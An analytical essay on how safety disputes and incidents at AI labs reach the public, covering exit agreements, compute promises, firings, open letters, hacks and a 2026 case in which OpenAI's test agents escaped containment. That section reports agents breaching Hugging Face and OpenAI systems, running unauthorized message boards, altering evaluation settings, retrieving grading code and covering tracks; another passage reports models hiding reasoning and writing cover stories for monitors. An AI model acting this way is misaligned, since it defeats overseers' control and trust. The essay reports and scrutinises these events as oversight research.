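TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* described reports in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-compete clauses to keep departing staff from joining rivals for months. Some senior researchers had a year of garden leave, during which the company pays people not to work for anyone else, and one former employee complained that a year is "forever in AI".

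A non-compete clause doesn't forbid criticism, and DeepMind pays employees while they wait it out. No one alleged that employees had to keep the clause secret, which helps explain why several of them described it to reporters. The clause can still delay leaks, because someone spending a year on DeepMind's payroll has a good reason not to annoy the company, and their knowledge of its research is a year older by the time they join a competitor.

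### The terms now

OpenAI has not indicated that it brought back the non-disparagement clause. It still enforces confidentiality, as in the October firings reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026). *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Former employees can now call OpenAI reckless, but they may not be free to reveal the internal evidence needed to persuade people.

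OpenAI also still has power over former employees because it controls when they can sell their shares. In 2024, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company didn't expect this to change, but did not promise that critics could sell. The amounts have since grown, and *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff have cashed out $14 billion. But not everyone has been able to sell. Fortune (2026) interviewed a researcher who had just left OpenAI to start a company and was trying not to think about his vested equity, which was still locked up. If OpenAI goes public, its former employees will eventually be able to sell without its permission.

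OpenAI also ended a restriction on when new employees' equity vests, Fortune (2025) reported in December. This makes the company more attractive to recruits, but it also gives them equity to lose sooner.

Equity at Anthropic starts to vest after six months. Jacob Coxon resigned after four months and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer stood to gain from a higher company valuation. His case differs from Kokotajlo's because he lost his Anthropic equity by leaving early, not by criticizing the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

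DeepMind's researchers are still bound by non-disclosure agreements. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that some of them had demanded an exemption. The public knows much less about the exit terms at Meta and xAI. OpenAI's exit agreements stayed secret for years, so the lack of complaints from former Meta and xAI employees isn't good evidence that the terms there are mild.

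## How do disputes between safety staff and management become public?

On 17 May 2024, the day Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, Jan Leike explained on X why he had just left the company. He and Ilya Sutskever had led its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power). Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

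### The missing computing power

When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The day after Leike's posts, Nex AI News' *OpenAI created a team to control 'superintelligent' AI* (2024) reported that, according to one team member, OpenAI had often refused requests for a fraction of that compute.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published on 21 May, gave a fuller account based on half a dozen sources. OpenAI divided its computing power among teams every quarter, and Superalignment's share never came close to 20 per cent. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's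 questions.

Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then depends on what the promise meant. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team would get 20 per cent of the computing power every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or little at first and most of it at the end. At 5 per cent a year, a team that lasted ten months was due about 4 per cent. If most of it was to come at the end, OpenAI had until 2027 to deliver it.

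Later reporting makes that defense hard to believe. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it actually got 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest, worst chips. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026) quotes these passages, along with Leike's remark that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

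Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever turned against Altman and the team lost its only influential advocate. One said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. Murati's remark fits this account better, though both could be true.

The refusals therefore stayed hidden for between six and ten months, even though the team had about 25 members and OpenAI had made the promise in public. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Leike's posts and Piper's article probably made it easier for them to talk, since both came out days before Kahn's story.

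The computing budget is still unpublished after more than two years. In July 2024 several senators wrote to OpenAI asking what percentage of its computing it was actually devoting to safety research. OpenAI's reply described its computing promise as a commitment to AI safety and didn't make clear how it was counting.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet the model's mid-May launch date. Three people told the Post that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

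This was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI had also made a voluntary promise to the White House to test new models rigorously.

A representative of the preparedness team defended the tests to the paper, also anonymously and presumably with the company's approval. He agreed that they took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said it was long enough. In April he and OpenAI's leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team had also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. An official spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

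The two sides agreed on almost everything that happened but disagreed about whether it was good enough. The party, which is the detail people remember, is weak evidence that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result, because the company had a fallback. Even the unhappy employees had expected the model to pass. They were bothered that the company had treated its new procedure as an afterthought, and the representative came close to conceding this when he said his team was rethinking its whole approach.

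The first report came about two months after the tests and seems to have been accurate. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) gave the testing period as nine days, which may only reflect a different way of counting. OpenAI told the Post it would allow more time in future. But according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing.

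### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In spring 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information learned of the firings from one person, who apparently couldn't say what the two were accused of leaking. Its headline called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever, which encouraged readers to see his firing as revenge for the attempt to remove Altman.

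Aschenbrenner described his dispute with OpenAI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes his account in *OpenAI #8* (2024) and warns that it is only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, said he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI wasn't protecting its secrets well enough against spies, especially Chinese ones. He said he sent the memo to some of the directors after a serious security incident, and HR gave him an official warning for it.

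OpenAI later went through his communications. It objected to a planning document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. When he asked what the leak was, the company pointed to a line about preparing for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. It also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document, and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He said someone told him he was being fired, rather than just warned, because of the security memo.

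That July, OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised didn't lead to his departure. This contradicts his account, and no document that would settle the disagreement is public. The planning document might settle part of it if it were published, since readers could judge whether the line was secret.

The Information had the basic facts right, but its story didn't mention the security memo. Sending a memo to the board isn't a leak, because directors are supposed to know about their company's security. If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI punished him mainly for sending the memo and gave a leak as the reason. His equity, worth nearly $1 million, was about to vest, and OpenAI offered to let him have it if he signed the exit papers. He refused, so he was free to give his account publicly two months later.

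### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about.

The signers argued that whistleblower laws weren't enough because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried them didn't involve breaking the law. For example, rushing the GPT-4o tests may have broken the spirit of a voluntary pledge, but that isn't a crime, so an employee who complained to a reporter would have had little protection.

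The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked the labs to stop using non-disparagement clauses against people who criticize them over risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. It also asked them not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request caused most of the argument.

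Joshua Achiam, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called the letter "obviously crazy". He thought confidential information from a lab could be dangerous in itself, and that the letter would let safety staff publish it whenever they judged best. He wrote that lab leaders had long let their employees talk in public about AI killing everyone, as long as they didn't share confidential information. If safety staff claimed a right to break that rule, he predicted, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

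Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, because colleagues there regularly asked for her opinion before a launch, knowing she might delay it. She said they trusted her to be reasonable. Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, replied that the public could not check whether a lab was keeping its safety promises. An employee who saw a lab break one could complain only to the lab.

Achiam exaggerated when he said the letter gave staff "carte blanche". Its request for open criticism excluded trade secrets, and it said people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use a proper internal process. But it also said employees should be free to go to the public until such a process existed. By the signers' own account, most labs had none, so employees there could have gone public immediately, each deciding what was necessary to release. Mowshowitz, who sympathized with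 the signers, also thought this request went too far. He preferred that people break the rules only in an extreme case and accept the consequences.

None of this shows how much harm leaks about safety have done. The disclosures of 2024 were mostly about how managers behaved. Learning that OpenAI had refused its safety team some chips wouldn't help a competitor build a better model or a criminal build a weapon. Achiam's argument is much stronger for leaks that give details of a dangerous capability or an unrepaired security flaw. His point about trust is harder to dismiss, because a safety researcher can't fix or report a problem if colleagues keep them out of meetings.

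Many of the people most likely to speak then left. Fortune (2024) listed eight departures, including the co-founder John Schulman, and by August about half of OpenAI's safety staff had gone. In October Miles Brundage, who had led a team on preparing for artificial general intelligence, resigned after six years. He wrote that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish. His criticism was gentle, and he had shown Altman a draft.

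### Arguing in public

A new round of departures began in February 2026. An Anthropic researcher announced that he was leaving, partly to write poetry (Axios, *AI+*, 2026). *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly quitting. The same week, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had dismantled its mission alignment team, which Achiam had led (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026).

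These people, like Leike, were leaving, but in 2026 people who intended to stay also began to speak out. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that early that year nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI.

An even larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July. It had 1,171 signers at an early count and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask any lab to slow down yet.

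The 2026 statement is good evidence that worry about the pace of research was widespread, including at the top, but it doesn't show that staff were willing to challenge their managers. In 2024, no serving OpenAI employee would sign under their own name. Signing in 2026 carried very little risk, because the statement accused nobody and employees were agreeing with their bosses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed it as companies, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

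Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a long post on X, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) dates the posts to late on Tuesday 8 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, dates them a day earlier, which is probably a mistake, since Axios also puts his resignation on the Tuesday.

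Two of his former colleagues backed him under their own names while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superhuman AI. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

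Curi's claim that Coxon had blasted Anthropic's safety practices is a bit misleading. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon said he didn't believe Anthropic was cutting corners at the time, but he feared that competition would eventually force even a careful company to take bigger risks. Hubinger could therefore agree with him and still say that Anthropic was trying its best.

Critics suspect that such warnings are advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave them some reason for suspicion. Coxon denied it was a stunt, and he had given up his unvested Anthropic equity by leaving. Hubinger and Marks presumably still had theirs. But their views weren't new. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey, machine-learning researchers, most of whom had nothing to sell, typically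 put a 10 per cent chance on people losing control of advanced AI with disastrous results.

A harder problem is that the three men disclosed opinions. Nobody can check a 10 per cent chance of extinction against a document, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) admitted that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". There is also no delay between an event and its disclosure to measure, because nobody was hiding an event.

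### Why the labs put up with it

Three weeks later, on 2 October, Curi attributed this openness to the researchers' bargaining power. Very few people know how to improve the most advanced models, and in 2025 competition to hire them drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

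Few people know how to train a lab's next model, so the lab is more reluctant to fire one of them over an annoying post than an ordinary employee it could replace in a few weeks. It may lose months of work, and a competitor gets the benefit. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic. These researchers also have less reason than most people to fear being fired, since other labs will make them an offer almost immediately.

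Employees' ability to quit had already given them power at OpenAI years earlier. The company dropped its idea of making governments bid for its technology after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who opposed the plan, told the New Yorker that the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of starting a war between great powers.

Curi reported that Greg Brockman had recently dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized, and that OpenAI had come to support bills in Illinois and California on transparency and independent audits. Researchers and other employees said they had helped cause the change. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology. Executives were also reacting to a political backlash against AI, so it's hard to tell how much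 of the change was due to the researchers.

Researchers with scarce skills can criticize their employers fairly freely, but they still risk their jobs if they show anyone the evidence. The day before Curi's article, OpenAI fired three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which fits the rule Achiam described in 2024. Staff who are less sought after, such as those in policy or operations, have less protection even for their opinions.

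### Two dozen anonymous sources

Confidential facts still mostly come from anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control". Some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

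Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profits first.

Some of this was already public, including evidence that the companies have stronger models than they sell. In August Anthropic had described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman had said OpenAI's unreleased models showed misalignment to various degrees, meaning that they didn't always pursue what their makers wanted. An unreleased Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one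 of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

The new claims, which were about control, have the least evidence. Mills gave no test records, didn't name the models that resisted control or describe the tests, and didn't say how often a model hid its reasoning. "Difficult, if not impossible" could describe anything from a nuisance that engineers fix in a week to a reason to stop the whole project. The researcher she quoted at greatest length predicted that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. That prediction may well be right, but it isn't evidence that a model did this in a test.

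The Axios article's two dozen sources are a lot for a news story and make invention very unlikely, but they don't show how many employees agree. OpenAI and Anthropic together have at least 6,000 staff. Axios could have found that many sources just as easily if 5 per cent of staff, or at least 300 people, were this worried as if half were. Some of the sources may also have heard about the tests from one another. The headline on Axios' page, which called the models "too powerful to ever release", went further than the article, in which some insiders expected to solve the problem.

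Mills quoted replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company denied the story in them. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work. These replies make the general picture more credible, since a company with well-behaved models would probably have said so, but they don't confirm any particular test result.

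Most likely, serious control problems exist, people who work on them are alarmed, and outsiders can't yet tell how bad the problems are. The companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing their test results.

### Are safety staff unusual?

Safety researchers may be more willing to talk than other employees. Many joined a lab because they thought AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may consider losing a job minor by comparison. They also tend to have friends at other labs and at nonprofits who will respect them for speaking. A salesperson or an accountant who sees something troubling has less of this motivation and support, so frequent stories about safety disputes don't mean that a lab's other secrets are equally likely to come out.

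Safety staff have often been slow to speak publicly. About 25 people on the Superalignment team saw OpenAI turn down their requests, but the public heard nothing until their leader had quit. Kokotajlo told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", according to the New York Times, but said so publicly only after he had left. Staff with weaker motives to speak probably wait even longer.

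Anonymous sources also choose what to reveal, and in these disputes most of them had lost the argument. Their choices seem to have affected the emphasis more than the facts. OpenAI's own representative confirmed that the GPT-4o tests had taken one week, and Leike's signed posts matched what Kahn's anonymous sources said. But readers heard very little from managers about why they made these decisions. McGrew and Murati may have had a good reason to give the chips to other teams, such as demand from ChatGPT's users. Neither answered Kahn's questions, and the public didn't learn what Murati had told Leike until about two years later, from the New Yorker.

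## How much comes out about security and safety incidents?

Early in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the computers on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI had not announced the break-in when Leopold Aschenbrenner alluded to it on a podcast in June 2024, calling it a serious security incident. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), published in The Star, is a reprint of the Times story.

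### The break-in that hundreds of employees knew about

This case is the best evidence that a lab's secrets don't leak easily. Executives told the board about the hack, and in April 2023 they told the staff at a company meeting in San Francisco. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) describes the audience as the whole company. Neither article gives a headcount, but OpenAI had roughly 770 employees that November and was growing fast, so it probably had 400 or 500 in April. Some employees must have missed the meeting, but news of a hack spreads quickly among colleagues.

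News of the hack took about 15 months to reach the public. Either each person who knew was very unlikely to talk or, as with the exit agreements, they had the same reasons for keeping quiet. Both are plausible, since employees were bound by confidentiality terms, many held equity, and a hack that hadn't hurt any customers may not have seemed worth risking a job over. A reporter may also have heard about it earlier and been unable to confirm it.

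The Times's two anonymous sources also explained why management said nothing in public. The hacker hadn't taken any information about customers or partners. Executives also thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no links to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the incident a national security threat. They didn't inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The point about customers is reasonable, since most people expect a company to tell them about a hack only if it affects them. The point about national security is weaker, because executives were guessing who the hacker was and the FBI was better equipped to find out. They also couldn't know who might get the material later. Some employees worried that China could steal OpenAI's technology in a similar way, and Aschenbrenner made this argument in his memo to the board.

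His podcast appearance probably helped to end the secrecy by giving reporters an unexplained incident to ask about. But OpenAI has apparently never published a technical account of the hack. More than three and a half years later, outsiders still rely on two anonymous people for information about what the hacker took.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India stayed hidden for about as long. In 2022 Microsoft used GPT-4 in Bing there before its joint safety board with OpenAI had approved the model. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the New Yorker's investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test. Bing users had no way of telling which model was answering them.

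Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. OpenAI's lead counsel has rejected the allegations, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that people at the company had "kind of completely ignored" the incident.

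The test became public no later than March 2025, in the extract from Keach Hagey's book. The New York Times had probably reported it in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo and other insiders took their complaints to the paper, about a year and a half after the test took place. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the Times that the India tests hadn't involved GPT-4, and the company later confirmed that they had. Shaw may not have known, but nobody outside the two companies could have shown that his denial was wrong, even though it concerned a plain technical fact.

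### Who announced the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and these were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to go public, announcing in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July that an autonomous AI system had got into part of its infrastructure. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose model was responsible. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not identify who was responsible.

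OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) compiled the dates from a talk OpenAI gave on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. On the day Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered an intrusion into its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

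The attack began on 11 July, so the public heard about the break-in after five days and about OpenAI's part in it after ten. Both lags were much shorter than 15 months.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the Black Hat talk also revealed that the agents had broken into OpenAI's own research computers that month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* described a September disclosure that OpenAI had responded to this intrusion by shutting down a service it used for training, on 20 July. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* quoted OpenAI as saying that five agents had run commands on its research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

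On 26 August OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a long technical report. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) highlighted OpenAI's admission that it had seen models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warnings. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI cleared out the messages they had been leaving for one another, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training.

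Several OpenAI researchers told outside investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May, so quite a few employees must have known about some of this. Apparently none of them told the press before the company's announcements. One talked to TIME afterward, and Blumenthal quotes the remark that inside OpenAI "related incidents have been happening for a while".

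### What METR was allowed to examine

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's report. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a message board OpenAI hadn't authorized, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

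OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problem, and the break-in to its research computers, which METR dates to between 13 and 19 July.

This exclusion also weakened METR's findings about what it did examine. By 19 July the agents had enough control over their message board's server to delete or edit messages, and OpenAI didn't copy them until the following day. METR thought tampering was unlikely but couldn't check, because it had no transcripts from that week.

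OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. It also cut some details about how it had trained the main model. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

The investigation also had limits that OpenAI's rules didn't cause. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. METR also said it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this had influenced its judgement while drafting, but it stood by its findings. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's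 models, worth roughly $400,000.

According to Blumenthal's summary, the New York Times reported on 3 September that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, allowed data from only a single week and limited other access. Much of this was already in METR's report, which set out its scope on the first pages. Nearly all of the transcripts did come from a single week, though the official scope was 18 days. The investigators weren't consistent about the period, as Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title as the report, wrote that OpenAI had defined it as 7 to 13 July.

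In OpenAI's defense, it let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way. The original plan was a two-day visit, but when METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them about four times as many transcripts. METR still wants future investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks investigators should be able to answer, such as whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the company's fixes would work. Answering them could take weeks or months.

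### Posts on an abandoned German website

After METR's report, researchers with no access to OpenAI found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The agents had apparently used the site to communicate with one another for weeks. Other researchers then found signs that agents had taken over more websites.

Anyone can type "OpenAI" on a post, so the name is weak evidence of who wrote it. But the researchers also suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had acted to cut off the agents' access. If they're right, OpenAI didn't tell the public about the posts, which came to light more than two months later.

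Blumenthal wrote to Altman on 9 September to ask when OpenAI had found out that its agents were using other sites, why it hadn't disclosed this, and whether METR had received any data about the German site. He also asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and gave the company until 24 September to reply. His letter indicates what a well-informed outsider still didn't know seven weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, but it relies on press reports and public research and contains no inside information.

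Outsiders continued to find incidents. On 1 October the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

### The dismissals of October 2026

That article was mainly about OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Balesni had also worked on it, and Wang helped run a program on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

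The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Its sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organization, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). In a vaguer statement that day, OpenAI accused them, without naming them, of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." The researchers say they didn't tell the press they had been fired, so the Journal presumably heard it from someone else who knew of the company's accusation. That person may have leaked it or had permission to share it.

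On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each also posted an explanation online.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Forlini reports that he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, OpenAI was making up its policies for the investigation as it went along, and he had tried to follow the ones in place at the time.

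Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by people. He said that board members and top executives knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

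Wang's explanation was different. She had received access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

All three denied telling The Information about the technique behind Astra. They said they didn't know who had, and that the article had undermined their work to get companies to agree to limits on such techniques. They also mentioned a rumor about a shared memo from the board. They called it a mistaken assumption and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

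OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but gave no specifics and didn't connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

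OpenAI has published nothing showing that any of the three shared something they shouldn't have, and nobody has identified The Information's source. The researchers' accounts are more specific than OpenAI's and therefore easier to disprove. Wang's request to IT should have left a record. Directors could confirm whether they knew about Balesni's work, and a dated copy of the policy would show how clear it was when Korbak was talking to METR. OpenAI hasn't used any such record against the researchers, which counts slightly in their favor. But employers often refuse to discuss why they fired someone, and if there were several violations, each researcher may have described only the most defensible one.

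If Wang's account is complete, the Journal's sources seem to have been at least partly wrong, since an email she opened by accident has nothing to do with an outside organization. OpenAI may have had another complaint against her that neither side has mentioned.

### What a victim or an auditor adds

Most of the records that could settle the argument about the firings belong to OpenAI. Korbak's case is a partial exception, because METR has its own copies of whatever he sent it. METR could say whether he sent anything unusual, though it would risk losing OpenAI's cooperation.

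Hugging Face didn't need OpenAI's permission to publish what was in its own logs, and it did so within a week. An incident is difficult to keep quiet when it has a victim outside the lab, even one that hasn't noticed the attack, because somebody eventually has to tell the victim that its credentials were compromised. In 2023 the hacker's only victim was OpenAI, so the company could decide by itself whether to tell anyone else.

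A victim's logs record only part of an incident, though. Hugging Face could describe the intruder's actions in detail but couldn't say who it was, why it had attacked or what had gone wrong beforehand. The public learned about the May escapes and the 4 July outage from OpenAI, one to three months after they happened. Neither had an outside victim who might have announced it. By August, OpenAI already had to explain how its agents had come to attack another company. It might have disclosed the escapes and the outage without that pressure, but its silence about the 2023 hack makes that doubtful.

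An auditor can see and check the company's side of an incident. METR counted the agents and read their reasoning, which Hugging Face could not have done. METR also published a list of what it hadn't examined, so reporters and senators knew what to ask about next. But it depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI chose the dates for METR to examine after it knew what had happened on them.

Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI would find it much harder to steer evaluators toward a particular week if they already had access when something went wrong. The three researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict that access. Even if OpenAI keeps the promise, it will probably want to approve what evaluators publish, as it did with METR's report.

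## What has leaked from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI?

Most of the cases so far involve OpenAI. It may leak more than its competitors, or it may only get more attention. Reporters have also obtained internal documents from the other four companies, sometimes within a day.

### Google and DeepMind

Timnit Gebru co-led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division. In November 2020 her superiors told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. The paper warned that these models absorb bias from their training text, are hard to audit and use a lot of electricity. She complained in an email to an internal list for women researchers and their allies. On 2 December, she said on Twitter that Google had fired her over the email.

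The next day, Bloomberg's *Google’s Co-Head of Ethical AI Says She Was Fired for Email* (2020) reported that the email's contents were unknown. Gebru couldn't share it because Google had locked her out of her account. Then Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full, along with a message that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, had sent to staff that Thursday morning. Gebru announced her exit herself, so there was no lag before the first report, and the documents followed within about a day.

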